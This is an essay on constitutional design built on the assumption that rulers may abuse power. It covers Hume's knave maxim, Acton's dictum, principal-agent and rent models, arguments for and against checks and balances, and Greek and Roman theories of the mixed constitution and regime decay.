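# Constitutional design premised on the untrustworthiness of rulers

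## Why constitutions assume that rulers will abuse power

Many writers, and many of the people who drafted actual constitutions, thought that institutions should be designed as if those who hold power will abuse it, whether or not most of them would. Machiavelli stated a version of this premise of distrust in the early sixteenth century, and Hume and Montesquieu did so in the eighteenth. James Madison relied on it when he defended the proposed US Constitution in *Federalist* 51. The premise is a rule for designing institutions rather than a description of rulers, so someone who believes that nearly every minister and judge is honest can consistently accept it.

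### Hume's maxim and its relatives

The best-known statement of this assumption comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He repeats a maxim he credits to earlier "political writers", that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest, and should arrange matters so that this interest leads him to serve the public good. Without such an arrangement, citizens have only the good will of their rulers to protect them, which Hume considers no security at all.

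Hume then admits it is odd that the maxim should be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact", since most people are not knaves. He gives two reasons why it holds in politics. The first is that people will do for their party what they would be ashamed to do for themselves. Concern for their reputation normally restrains them, but partisans win their own side's approval for whatever they do for it, and they soon learn to despise the other side's complaints. The second is that an assembly acts by majority, so once self-interest moves the majority, the whole body behaves as if no member cared about the public. Hume adds that self-interest will always move the majority, which makes the maxim somewhat less false in fact than he claims.

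Both reasons concern groups, so they explain why a parliament of fairly decent people may act like a knave, but they explain much less about a king. At the end of the essay, Hume separately argues that monarchs and their ministers differ in ambition, ability and popularity. The same grant of power may therefore be too great for one and too small for the next, and no designer can fix the right amount in advance.

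Hume's own test case, the British House of Commons, was awkward for his argument. He thought the Commons could have taken over the rest of the constitution, because it alone granted money, it could attach conditions to every grant, and the royal veto was little more than a formality. The Crown kept it in check by handing out offices, which enough members wanted. Opponents called this corruption. Hume excluded outright bribery from his defence but thought some influence of this kind was necessary, because the members' private interest restrained the ambition of the House. Even so, he also relied on what he called the honest part of the House to maintain the balance.

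Alexander Hamilton took the maxim from Hume's essay, as the National Constitution Center's introduction to Hume's *Essays Moral, Political and Literary* notes, and Hume was the fourth most-cited secular author in America between 1760 and 1800. But the American founders saw more in politics than a contest of knaves. Zubia (2026) argues in *Beyond Hume* that Madison put reason and conscience first and treated the clash of interests as a secondary mechanism.

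In *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, Niccolò Machiavelli writes that anyone who founds a republic must presuppose that all men are bad and will act on it whenever they get the opportunity. If their malice stays hidden for a while, time will bring it out. His example is Rome. After the Romans expelled their kings, the Tarquins, the nobles treated the common people kindly because they feared that ill-treated commoners might side with the Tarquins, who were still alive. The city seemed to be in harmony, and an observer judging the nobles by their conduct would have seen no need to restrain them. Once the Tarquins were dead, the nobles began to abuse the people in every way they could. After much disorder, Rome created the tribunes, officers who stood between the people and the Senate, to restrain the nobles as fear of the Tarquins once had.

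In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argues from experience that every man with power "is apt to abuse it" and carries his authority as far as it will go. He adds that even virtue needs limits, so the warning applies to good rulers too. He concludes that power must check power.

### Where "power tends to corrupt" comes from

Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote the sentence that most people would now quote for this premise, but he wrote it for a different purpose. It comes from his letter of 5 April 1887 to the Anglican historian Mandell Creighton, which survives in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton had reviewed two volumes of Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton edited. In his covering letter, Acton described the review as "the work of an enemy", according to the appendix to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*.

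Acton and Creighton were arguing about how historians should judge the dead. As Acton read him, Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton replied that any presumption should run against holders of power and should grow with their power. No court had tried these people, so historians had to hold them responsible. He wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He added that he would hang Elizabeth I and William III if the stories of the murders they ordered were true. He did not propose a council, veto, term of office or any other institution.

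Most people who quote Acton's line drop "tends to". Even Liberty Fund's catalogue page for the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* gives it as "power corrupts". The omission matters because a tendency leaves room for rulers who resist it, though Acton allows no such room when power is absolute. The dictum also does not obviously serve Acton's purpose of judging historical figures severely. Herbert Butterfield observed in *The Whig Interpretation of History* that it could excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn one. If the office corrupted the ruler, perhaps the office is to blame. That idea is of little use to someone who wants to condemn rulers, but it is close to what a constitutional designer needs. Creighton came near it in his reply when he asked whether hanging every statesman in Europe would improve matters.

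### Rents, principals and agents

Hume's knave is after what economists call rents, which are benefits that holders of power take for themselves at the public's expense. Rents can be unlawful, like bribes, or lawful, like staff whom a minister uses for private errands. The economist Tommaso Nannicini's lecture slides, *The Elusive Quest for Good Politicians*, list both kinds separately from the official wage. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), describes the motive with Jeremy Bentham's phrase "sinister interests", meaning interests that conflict with the general good.

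Rents are hard to observe because the people who take them have reason to hide them, but they can leave traces. India requires candidates for higher office to disclose their assets. *Selecting the Best of Us?* (Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Fisman and co-workers used these disclosures to compare election winners with runners-up. The winners' wealth grew significantly faster each year. The researchers had picked four states for their high levels of corruption, so the result is weak evidence about Indian politicians in general, and faster growth does not show where the money came from. But since the runners-up also stood for election, the gap is hard to attribute to the sort of person who runs.

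The usual explanation of how rulers can take rents treats them as agents, who act on behalf of someone else, the principal, as the manager of a block of flats acts for its owner. A manager who wants things the owner does not want, and knows things the owner cannot see, can pad a repair bill, and the owner may never find out. Citizens are in the owner's position. In one family of models that Dal Bó and Finan (2018) review in *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection*, politicians know their own character but voters do not, and politicians use this advantage to extract rents. Voters use elections both to pick good politicians and to discipline those in office. These aims conflict because a bad politician who wants another term behaves like a good one, so voters learn less from the record.

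The analogy with the flats fails in one respect. An owner who catches the manager stealing can go to a court that does not work for the manager, but rulers may command the police, appoint the judges and write the rules for the next election. Besides an employer's ordinary remedies, citizens therefore need other agents strong enough to stop their rulers.

### Selection, corruption and insurance

All this explains how rulers could abuse power, but not why we should expect them to. Writers in this tradition conflate three claims about that. The selection claim is that bad people seek power, the corruption claim is that power makes people worse, and the insurance claim is that nobody can tell in advance who will abuse it.

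Acton suggests within a few lines both that power corrupts people and that bad people are more likely to gain it. Chaudhuri and colleagues associate him with the first explanation, corruption, and associate the second, selection, with George Bernard Shaw, who is said to have called politics the last resort of scoundrels. But immediately after his dictum that power tends to corrupt, Acton writes that great men are "almost always bad men", even when they have influence and no authority. Authority cannot have corrupted people who never held it, so their badness must have some other source, presumably the kind of person who becomes great. His presumption against the powerful resembles the argument for designing constitutions as insurance against bad rulers, although he applies it as a historian to past deeds, and a constitution's designer has to apply it before rulers act.

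Evidence is mixed on whether people who seek office are less honest and humble than the public. In *Too honest and humble to run for office?*, Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland, measuring honesty-humility, a personality trait that combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and freedom from greed. People who scored low on it were more likely to have thought about running for office, to consider themselves qualified, to report that someone had asked them to run, and to have run. The same article cites an earlier Danish study in which parliamentary candidates scored higher on the trait than the public did, but those scores were self-reported, and candidates have some reason to describe themselves favorably.

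In 2018 Chaudhuri and colleagues recruited 195 newly elected village councillors in West Bengal who had not yet taken office, 205 councillors with at least one past term, and 100 ordinary citizens. Each person threw a die 30 times in private and received money for every six they reported. The researchers could not tell whether any individual lied, but they could compare the groups' reports. The newcomers appeared more honest than the citizens, which counts against the idea that dishonest people are more likely to enter office. The experienced councillors appeared less honest than the newcomers, as the claim that power corrupts predicts. But the study compared different people at one time, and 161 of the 205 experienced councillors were outgoing members from earlier elections, who may have been less honest from the start. Psychologists have found some evidence that power changes people.

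The insurance claim does not depend on any of this. It requires only that some rulers will be bad and that nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. John Stuart Mill puts it most clearly, in a chapter of the same book called *Ought Pledges to Be Required from Members of Parliament?*. He says constitutional government has to assume that holders of power will abuse it, "not because it always is so" but because things naturally tend that way, and designers should take the same precautions as if abuse were certain. He was writing about voters, whose power over their representatives he thought as open to abuse as any other. His father, James Mill, had been blunter, and a single decent ruler would refute his claim but not his son's. In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on the “sinister interests” of those who wield political power*, he says that a man with power over others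 *will* use it for an evil purpose.

A check on rulers can be worth having even when most rulers are decent, provided it prevents enough harm under the bad ones. Suppose that one ruler in twenty is bad, and that a check would prevent 100 units of harm under a bad ruler but cause 2 units, through delay and lost energy, under every ruler. On average, the check prevents 5 units of harm per ruler and causes 2, so it is worth having. More generally, a check is worth having when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that a ruler is bad, *L* is the harm the check prevents under a bad ruler, and *c* is the harm it causes under any ruler.

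A designer with no justified estimate of *p* may choose the rules under which the worst outcome is least bad, which amounts to treating every officeholder as a bad one. Vermeule describes this case in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, where he also reads Hume's maxim as a presumption for designers. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended the maxim as a precaution of this general kind.

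Constitutional safeguards also protect against rulers who are not knaves. Karl Popper asked how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers" cannot do too much damage, a question that the United States Studies Centre's *the writer who warned against rising authoritarianism* quotes. McArthur, in *Laws Not Men*, finds a similar idea in Hume, for whom a civilised government has laws that work whatever the intentions or abilities of the people in office. Hume imagines a dispute over an estate between a rich, foolish enemy of his and a poor, sensible friend with a large family to support. Left to his own discretion, he says, he would do all he could for the friend, whoever owned the land, even if he cared only about the public interest.

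A designer's choice of device depends on which claim is true. If the problem is selection, the designer needs to change who seeks office. *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk* (Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider, 2020) reports a laboratory contest in which dishonest people entered the political race in disproportionate numbers. Letting voters see the entry stage prevented this. Dal Bó and Finan conclude from the research that higher official salaries tend to improve the pool of candidates, while more scope for rents makes it worse. Term limits alone would do little to improve selection, because successors come from the same pool.

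If corruption is the trouble, a test at the entrance is nearly useless. The West Bengal newcomers would have passed it. The remedy is to limit how much power people hold and how long they hold it. And a designer who simply cannot tell good rulers from bad wants devices that work on whoever turns up: another body that can refuse, review or remove, and a fixed date of departure, which at least limits the time that an undetected knave has. The main devices are these:

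- A mixed constitution gives the one, the few and the many each a share of power, so that each restrains the others.
- The separation of powers assigns lawmaking, execution and judging to different bodies with different members. Checks and balances let one body block, review or remove another.
- Rotation in office forces officeholders to leave after a fixed time. Term limits are its familiar modern form.
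- Enforcement is what the other devices rest on. Madison called a written limit a parchment barrier when nobody has both the motive and the means to enforce it. A constitution is self-enforcing when those with power find it in their interest to obey, because others would act together against a breach.

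## The case for designing against the worst ruler, and what it costs

Constitutional rules that restrain bad rulers also hinder good ones, so defenders of designing against the worst ruler have to show that the rules prevent more harm than they cause. Critics reply that the defenders have left out some harms, including the possibility that distrust makes rulers worse.

### Why harm grows faster than abuse

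Brennan and Buchanan set out the best-known modern defence in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), in the chapter online at Econlib as *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. They start with a client who wants a house built, looks for a builder with a good reputation, and avoids anyone who seems likely to cheat. The client's lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect the client if the builder turns out to be one.

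This explains why a drafter should think about rogues, but not how much to sacrifice for protection against them. In a contract, that protection costs a lawyer's fee, while a constitutional limit can have much larger drawbacks. Brennan and Buchanan discuss an early 1980s proposal to add a balanced-budget rule to the US Constitution. The rule would stop politicians from running deficits for their own advantage, but it might also stop a far-sighted government from steadying the economy. Brennan and Buchanan concede that designers who assume politicians are self-interested will favour such limits, so the assumption needs a justification.

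Their justification is that harm grows faster than abuse. If a ruler diverts a little of the public budget, citizens lose the services they value least. As the ruler takes more, citizens lose services they value more, so each additional amount does more harm. A ruler who is worse than average therefore adds more harm than a ruler who is better than average by the same amount prevents. As a result, a designer who plans for the average ruler will underestimate the average harm.

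Brennan and Buchanan illustrate this with an example in which half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive one. If demand is linear, the loss to society is proportional to the square of the output that a monopolist holds back. Suppose a profit-maximiser holds back 2 units and causes a loss of 4. A firm that held back the average amount, 1 unit, would cause a loss of 1, but the average loss across both groups is 2. Anyone who reasons from the average monopolist therefore gets half the true figure. Brennan and Buchanan call the resulting caution "quasi-risk aversion", since even a designer with no dislike of risk should lean toward the worst case.

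The same arithmetic also limits how pessimistic the model should be. A firm that caused the correct average loss of 2 would hold back about 1.4 units, more than the average of 1 but well below the worst case of 2. Treating every monopolist as a profit-maximiser would put the average loss at 4, twice the true figure. So the argument supports assuming that rulers are worse than the evidence shows typical rulers to be, but not as bad as Hume's maxim assumes. Brennan and Buchanan partly acknowledge this by placing the right model only "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than the average, but they then defend the fully self-interested model as near enough.

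Kogelmann (2015) argues in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* that every existing defence of the self-interest model fails, including the argument from increasing costs. But a designer can do without the model by accepting that some rulers may be knaves and estimating how many there would be and how much harm they would do.

### How many knaves it takes

Suppose that a decent ruler without checks yields 10 units of public benefit, and a knave without checks yields −100. Checks slow the decent ruler, which reduces the benefit to 7, but they also limit the knave's result to −10.

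| | Decent ruler | Knave | Average if 5% are knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | +10 | −100 | +4.5 |
| Checks | +7 | −10 | +6.15 |

If *p* is the chance that a ruler is a knave, the average yield is 10 − 110*p* without checks and 7 − 17*p* with them. The average is higher with checks when 93*p* is greater than 3, which means when more than one ruler in 31, or about 3.2%, is a knave.

The result depends heavily on the −100 assumed for an unchecked knave. If that figure were only −20, checks would not be worthwhile until about 23% of rulers were knaves. If it were −1,000 and checks still held it to −10, they would be worthwhile at 0.3%. The same designer can therefore reasonably put tight limits on whoever commands the army and loose ones on whoever manages the parks. Some abuses also outlast the ruler who commits them. In *Is Every Man a Knave?*, Matson gives the example of a constitution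 that lets the executive suspend it, which he thinks would not survive a single ambitious demagogue.

So far the example assumes that checks don't change who becomes a ruler, but they may. Some decent people will refuse an office in which a committee can reopen every decision they make, while a knave who wants the office badly enough will put up with it. Suppose that 5% of unchecked rulers are knaves, so that government without checks yields 4.5 on average. Checked government yields 7 − 17*q*, where *q* is the share of knaves among checked rulers. It remains better until *q* reaches 2.5/17, or about 14.7%, which is nearly three times the share among unchecked rulers.

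That margin shrinks quickly as knaves become rarer among unchecked rulers. If 4% of unchecked rulers are knaves, checks stop being worthwhile once knaves make up 8.2% of checked rulers. If 10% are, the threshold is 47%. If more than about 18% are, checks are worthwhile even if they drive out every decent candidate, because a government made up entirely of checked knaves does less harm than the unchecked mixture.

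Checks may also discourage the decent people who stay. With 5% knaves in both cases, a decent ruler's yield under checks could fall from 7 to about 5.3 before checks lost their advantage. This limit is much tighter than the one on candidates, and we would expect this kind of loss if the best-known objection to the premise is right.

### Whether distrust makes people worse

The economist Bruno Frey published that objection in 1997 and restated it in a working paper with the same title, *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (Frey, 2002). He accepts that a constitution must be strict enough to deter people who would exploit it, but argues that it should fundamentally convey trust in citizens and politicians, because distrustful laws can destroy the good will on which government also depends. He therefore disagrees with Brennan and Buchanan about how much distrust to build into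 a constitution and how to express it.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, explain the mechanism and use it to challenge the argument from growing harm. People who feel that someone else controls their conduct lose their own motive for it. They may also feel that nobody recognises their good intentions, and lose some of the self-respect that supported those intentions. A designer who prepares for the worst behaviour may therefore help cause it. But people who help make a rule, or who see it as supporting them, may become more willing to follow it.

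Their main evidence comes from Swiss taxpayers in 1965, 1970 and 1978. Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how much citizens can decide directly through meetings, referendums and initiatives. In the most directly democratic cantons, taxpayers concealed a share of income 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, after the researchers allowed for audits, fines, tax rates and several other factors. In the purely representative cantons, the share was 4 points above the average. Cantons may differ in other ways that affect honesty, such as how well neighbours know one another's affairs, so the comparison cannot establish that voting rights caused the difference.

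Even if they did, the finding is about taxpayers, and the premise of distrust is about rulers. A referendum lets voters overrule their representatives, so the cantons where citizens paid their taxes most honestly were also those where politicians had the least freedom to ignore voters. The Swiss evidence is compatible with a constitution that trusts citizens but distrusts officeholders, and it gives little reason to relax the limits on officeholders.

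Brennan and Buchanan reply that a lack of protection can drive out virtue too. They imagine pairs of people who would benefit from cooperating and who care about each other enough to value the other's dollar at ten cents. Cheating an honest partner would gain them only a dollar, so they prefer to stay honest. Staying honest with a cheat, however, costs them twenty dollars. If they can't tell whether a partner is honest, they will stay honest only when they expect about nine partners in ten to do the same. Below that level everyone cheats in self-defence, including people who would much rather not. An official who sees colleagues taking bribes without consequence is in a similar position.

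Laboratory experiments resemble the relation between citizens and rulers more closely than tax returns do, because they let one person control another. In the experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld 2006), an agent with 120 points chose how many to give to a principal, who gained two points for each point given. The principal could leave the agent free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment. Each agent stated in advance what he or she would give in either case.

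When the available minimum was 5, agents gave an average of 25.1 points if left free and 12.2 if controlled. With a minimum of 10, they gave 23.0 and 17.5. Controlled agents gave more only when the minimum was 20, averaging 25.4 points against 17.4 for free agents. Most agents gave less when controlled, and most of those who reacted badly said they took the decision as a sign of distrust. Weak control reduced giving the most because it offended the generous agents without forcing the selfish ones to give much.

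In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner ran four repetitions of the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants. They again found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to undermine the effect of control significantly, whereas in the original experiment they had outweighed it.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to constitutions. The principals in the laboratory chose whether to control a particular agent, and the agent knew that they could have refrained. A constitution binds whoever holds the office, and a new president has little reason to see a veto provision written two hundred years ago as a sign of personal distrust. Experimenters have also found that the hidden cost disappears when a minimum binds both parties. The crowding-out objection therefore limits the premise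 but does not defeat it. It gives designers reason to write general rules and to avoid petty controls that insult officials without stopping knaves. Frey would need evidence of a much larger effect on officeholders than anyone has found on students to defeat the premise where rulers can do great harm.

### Screening people before threatening them

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that designers should screen before they sanction, which reverses their usual order. In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* he contrasts strategies built around deviants, which set penalties high enough to deter the worst person, with strategies built around people disposed to comply. Screening means selecting people likely to behave well and removing temptations. For example, a rule barring judges from cases involving companies in which they own shares removes a temptation, and an honest judge has little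 reason to resent it. Sanctions come later and grow heavier only when gentler measures have failed.

Screening can replace checks when the stakes are moderate. In the example above, 5% of rulers are knaves and an unchecked knave yields −100. A screen that caught a little over a third of the knaves and rejected no decent candidates would bring the share of knaves below 3.2%, which is low enough to make the checks unnecessary. If an unchecked knave yielded −1,000, the screen would have to catch about 94% of the knaves to replace the checks.

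No known test of character comes near that. The screen would also have to work against the people most eager to get past it. Brennan and Buchanan compare the contest for office to an auction of a monopoly, in which whoever plans to exploit the monopoly most fully can afford to bid the most. They expect power to go likewise to people who value it highly and have projects that other citizens would not choose. Gradual sanctions are also weak against a ruler who can use the time between the first warning and the first serious penalty to dismiss whoever would impose it.

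Pettit's advice is good for most public offices, where someone stronger can step in if leniency proves a mistake, but it is much less safe at the top of a state. His objection limits the premise by giving designers something to try before penalties, but they still need checks for the knaves who get through.

### Precautions that create other dangers

Vermeule argues in *Precautionary Constitutionalism* that a precaution against one political risk can increase another. Many opponents of the proposed US Constitution feared that a standing army would become an instrument of tyranny. Banning one would have reduced that danger but left the country more exposed to invasion. A ban might also have weakened the Constitution without preventing an army. Madison argued in *Federalist* 41 that a nation in danger will raise an army even if its constitution forbids one, and that each such breach makes the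 next one easier.

The most obvious danger of this sort is paralysis. If several bodies must agree before a government can act, any of them can stop it from responding to a war or a financial collapse. Guardians are also a danger, because a court that can remove a president who breaks the constitution can also remove one who has merely displeased the judges. In *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (2000), Brennan later treated the question of who guards the guardians as central to public choice, the branch of economics that studies politics.

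Even a small chance of these dangers can outweigh the benefit of checks. With 5% knaves, checks raise the average yield in the example by 1.65 units, from 4.5 to 6.15. Suppose the checks also bring some chance of a disaster that lowers the yield by 100 units, either because the government cannot act or because a guardian abuses its office. If that chance exceeds 1.65% per ruler, the country would be better off without the checks.

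This objection defeats one version of the premise. A designer who considers only the worst outcome cannot conclude that power should always be limited, because tyranny and a government too weak to resist an invader are both terrible outcomes. Vermeule recommends weighing the risks on both sides, including those that precautions create. Under the version of the premise that survives, designers should give the harm done by bad rulers its full weight in that comparison, but they need not adopt every check that would restrain a knave. The worry about guardians is not an argument against distrust itself, since someone who fears that judges will abuse a power of removal is applying the premise to judges.

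### Who writes and enforces the rules

Applying the assumption of untrustworthiness to everyone raises a difficulty for Buchanan's proposals. He once asked the economist Richard Musgrave, who had more faith in government, whether he would put a muzzle on a pet tiger. Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), who retell the exchange in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, point out that a muzzle, once in place, works whatever the tiger is like. A constitutional limit, by contrast, works only if people design it well and enforce it. They quote Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's longtime collaborator, who observed that something must enforce the rules and that "whatever enforces them is itself unbounded".

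If the people who write and enforce the rules are also knaves, they have reason to write rules that serve themselves and to overlook breaches that benefit them. Farrant and Paganelli therefore conclude that Buchanan assumes knaves in everyday politics and something like angels at the constitutional stage, whereas Musgrave assumed angels in government. Buchanan partly admitted this problem in his argument when he and Brennan hoped for a new "civic religion" of scepticism toward politics, since a plan that depends on citizens changing their attitudes does not rely on rules alone.

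In Farrant and Paganelli's reading, Hume avoids the problem because he lets knaves check knaves at every level. The British constitution he admired grew without a designer, out of centuries of bargaining and conflict among people who wanted power for themselves, and it lasted because they kept obstructing one another. He thought that anyone strong enough to dismantle and rebuild the constitution would already be an absolute monarch, and cited Oliver Cromwell as proof that such a person does not give up the power.

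James Mill rejected this kind of balance on equally cynical grounds. He expected one of the three parts of the British constitution, the Crown, the Lords or the Commons, to eventually dominate the others. The historian Thomas Macaulay answered that self-interest kept the balance in place, because even if two of the parts agreed to subdue the third, each would have a reason to betray the agreement.

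Farrant and Paganelli probably make Hume seem more consistent than he was. They say he relies exclusively on knavery, but he also counted on the honest members of the Commons. Hume's account is also of limited help to people who have to draft a constitution now rather than wait for centuries of conflict to produce one.

Their criticism of Buchanan still refutes the idea that well-chosen rules can restrain rulers by themselves. The worked example depends on the same idea, because it assumes that checks always hold a knave to −10. If 5% of rulers are knaves and a knave who escapes the checks yields −100, the checks do more harm than good once they fail against more than about 37% of knaves. A drafter who accepts the premise therefore has to ask who would lose from a ruler's abuse, and whether the constitution gives them enough power to resist it.

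## Mixed constitutions and the theory of regime decay

The oldest way of giving people the power to resist their rulers is the mixed constitution, which usually combines a king or chief magistrate, a council of leading men and an assembly of citizens. Greek writers recommended it because they thought each simple form of rule decays into a corrupt form that serves the rulers.

### Plato and Aristotle on why simple forms fail

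In Plato's *Laws* (1926 translation), written in the fourth century BC, an Athenian says that too much power in a soul, like too much sail on a ship, upsets everything. He argues that no one who is young and answers to nobody can hold supreme power without falling into folly and earning the hatred of close friends. Elsewhere Plato extends this claim to people of any age.

Plato's example is three neighbouring Greek kingdoms, Argos, Messene and Sparta, which relied on sworn pledges to restrain their kings. In Argos and Messene the kings overrode the laws and ruined their states. Plato thinks it was a mistake to expect an oath to moderate a young man whose power could grow into tyranny. Sparta survived because others could obstruct its kings. It had two royal lines instead of one. A lawgiver, traditionally Lycurgus, then gave 28 elders equal weight with the kings in the most important matters,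 and a later reformer added officials called ephors to restrain the kings further.

Plato also explains why good rulers have bad successors. Cyrus of Persia spent his life as a soldier and left his sons to be raised in luxury at a court where nobody could contradict them. One son, Cambyses, killed his brother and then lost the throne. Darius, who had not grown up as a king's son, restored the kingdom but raised Xerxes the way Cyrus's sons had been raised, with much the same result.

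Aristotle, Plato's pupil, classified constitutions in Book III of the *Politics* by how many people rule and for whose benefit.

| Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' own good |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny |
| Few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Polity | Democracy |

Democracy is a pejorative term here, meaning that the poor majority governs in its own interest. A polity combines democratic and oligarchic rules. For instance, a city could fine rich men who avoid jury service, as oligarchies did, and pay poor men who serve, as democracies did. It could set the property qualification for the assembly between the usual oligarchic and democratic levels. Or it could elect its officials, which Greeks considered oligarchic, but let men without property stand. If the mixture is good, people can call the constitution both a democracy and an oligarchy.

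In Book V of the *Politics*, Aristotle explains revolutions mainly as quarrels about equality. The poor argue that people who are equally free should have equal shares of everything, and the rich argue that people with more wealth should have more of everything else. Each group rebels when its share falls short of what it thinks just. Insolent or greedy rulers make rebellion more likely. Aristotle saw no fixed order in these changes, and he thought constitutions turned into their opposites more often than into the forms most like them.

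Aristotle's polity gives rich and poor reasons to accept the constitution, but it does not depend on either group's power to stop the other. Lane (2026), in *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change*, calls this passive counterbalancing and contrasts it with the active kind that the historian Polybius described two centuries later, in which each part can correct the others.

### Polybius's cycle

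Polybius was a Greek politician whom the Romans took to Italy as a hostage after 168 BC. He wanted to explain how Rome had conquered nearly the whole known world in less than 53 years, and he thought its constitution was the main cause. In Book VI of *The Histories* (1923 translation), he first sets out the cycle that simple constitutions go through.

The cycle starts after a flood, famine or other disaster has destroyed civilisation. As the population recovers, people herd together and follow the strongest man. They also begin to resent ingratitude, because they can imagine suffering it themselves, and from this they form ideas of duty and justice. When the strong man enforces these ideas, people obey him out of approval instead of fear, and he becomes a king.

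Kingship becomes tyranny through inheritance. The early kings build walls, acquire land for their people and live much as everyone else does, so nobody envies them. Their descendants inherit safety and more food than they need. They decide that rulers should have special clothes and luxurious meals, and that nobody should refuse them sexually. Their subjects come to hate them, and the noblest and bravest, who are least able to bear the rulers' insolence, organise a conspiracy against them.

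The people gratefully entrust the state to the men who freed them, and this is aristocracy. At first these men put the common interest before everything else. Their sons, who have never known misfortune or lived as anyone's equals, turn to money-making, drinking and rape. This turns aristocracy into oligarchy, and the people kill or banish the oligarchs.

The people have suffered under a king and then under a few, so they now trust only themselves and set up a democracy. It works while some citizens still remember the oligarchs. By the time of the founders' grandchildren, people are so used to equality that they no longer value it. Rich men who cannot win power on merit spend their fortunes bribing the public, which learns to expect gifts. Eventually a bold leader who is too poor to win office leads the public in taking other people's property. The result is mob rule, with massacres and plunder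 that continue until the people find a new master and the cycle begins again.

Each decline has the same cause. The founders behave well because they remember living under bad government, while their heirs hold the same power but have no such memory. Polybius's account therefore differs from Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt, since the founders use their power well. It also implies that abolishing hereditary office would not be enough to prevent decay. In a democracy nobody inherits an office, but the founders' grandchildren still grow up taking freedom for granted.

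The cycle is much less convincing as history. Polybius says an observer may misjudge how long a stage will last but will seldom be wrong about which one comes next, so a state that fails to change on time is never evidence against his theory. He also compares constitutions to living things, which grow, reach their prime and die. Walbank (1998), in *A Greek Looks at Rome*, points out that this comparison is hard to reconcile with a cycle that has three high points and never ends.

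### What each part of Rome could withhold

Polybius compares the vice in each simple constitution to rust in iron or worms in timber, which destroy the material even when nothing outside harms it. His remedy is to combine the three good forms so that each checks the others. He thinks Lycurgus worked this out for Sparta by reasoning, whereas the Romans arrived at it through "many struggles and troubles".

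Two consuls, who served for a year, supplied the royal element. The Senate supplied the aristocratic one, and the people, who voted in assemblies and had tribunes to defend them, supplied the democratic one. Polybius lists what each could do to the others:

| | To the consuls | To the Senate | To the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consuls** | | None listed | Command citizens on campaign |
| **Senate** | Withhold grain, clothing and pay from their armies; replace them after a year; refuse to fund their triumphs | | Refuse relief to public contractors; supply the judges for most major civil cases |
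| **People** | Reject their treaties; make them account for their conduct on leaving office | Refuse to confirm its inquiries into capital crimes; pass laws against its privileges; stop its meetings through a tribune's veto | |

A consul at war could punish his soldiers and spend public money as he wished, so he looked like a king. But he needed the Senate's consent to feed his army and the people's consent to make peace. The Senate had a less obvious hold over ordinary citizens through contracts for public buildings, harbours, mines and land. According to Polybius, nearly everyone had some interest in these contracts, and the Senate could extend a contractor's deadline or release him from a contract he could not fulfil. Citizens who might need such favours were reluctant to oppose the Senate.

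Each part of the government fears what the others can do to it, so an attempt by one to gain power meets resistance from the start. Polybius thought that foreign danger would make all three cooperate, and that the checks would matter most in peacetime, when success made one of them overbearing.

His list gives the consuls no check on the Senate, perhaps because they had little reason to weaken it. Senators were former high officials who served for life, so a consul had a year in command and spent the rest of his career in the Senate.

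Even so, Polybius expected Rome to decay. Once it had no serious rival, prosperity would make life more extravagant and competition for office fiercer. The people would resent greedy politicians, listen to flattering ones, and finally refuse to obey their leaders or even to share power with them. The result would be mob rule, though the people would call it freedom and democracy. The mixed constitution only delays decay, and the conquests it makes possible help cause it. Walbank traces the forecast to what Polybius saw around him. In a later book, Polybius complains that luxury and the pursuit of popularity spread among young Romans after the conquest of Macedonia in 168 BC.

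### Cicero's harmony and Machiavelli's conflict

Cicero, a former consul, adapted Polybius's theory in *De re publica* in the 50s BC. He agreed that Rome's three elements had existed under its kings and had only later come into proportion. But as Walbank explains, Cicero's elements stay in proportion by cooperating under the guidance of the leading men rather than by checking one another. This resembles the "harmony of the orders" that Cicero hoped for in his own politics. His constitution therefore depends on the leading men deserving their position, which designers who distrust rulers would not assume.

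Machiavelli gives his account of the mixed constitution in *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, one chapter before his advice to presume that all men are bad. He retells Polybius's cycle and adds that hardly any state completes it more than once, because a better-governed neighbour usually conquers it first. He agrees that a monarchy, an aristocracy and a democracy within one city check each other. He argues that Rome got its mixed constitution through conflict, because the nobles gave the commons a share of power only out of fear of losing all of it.

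Machiavelli argues in the *Discourses on Livy* (Book I, chapter 4) that every republic contains a party of the nobles and a party of the people, and that all laws favourable to liberty come from the struggle between them. Other writers blamed this struggle for Rome's disorder. When the Roman commons wanted a law, they shouted in the streets, shut their shops, left the city or refused to enlist until the Senate gave way. But he says that in the more than three hundred years from the expulsion of the kings to the Gracchi, these disputes sent no more than eight or ten citizens into exile and led to very few executions.

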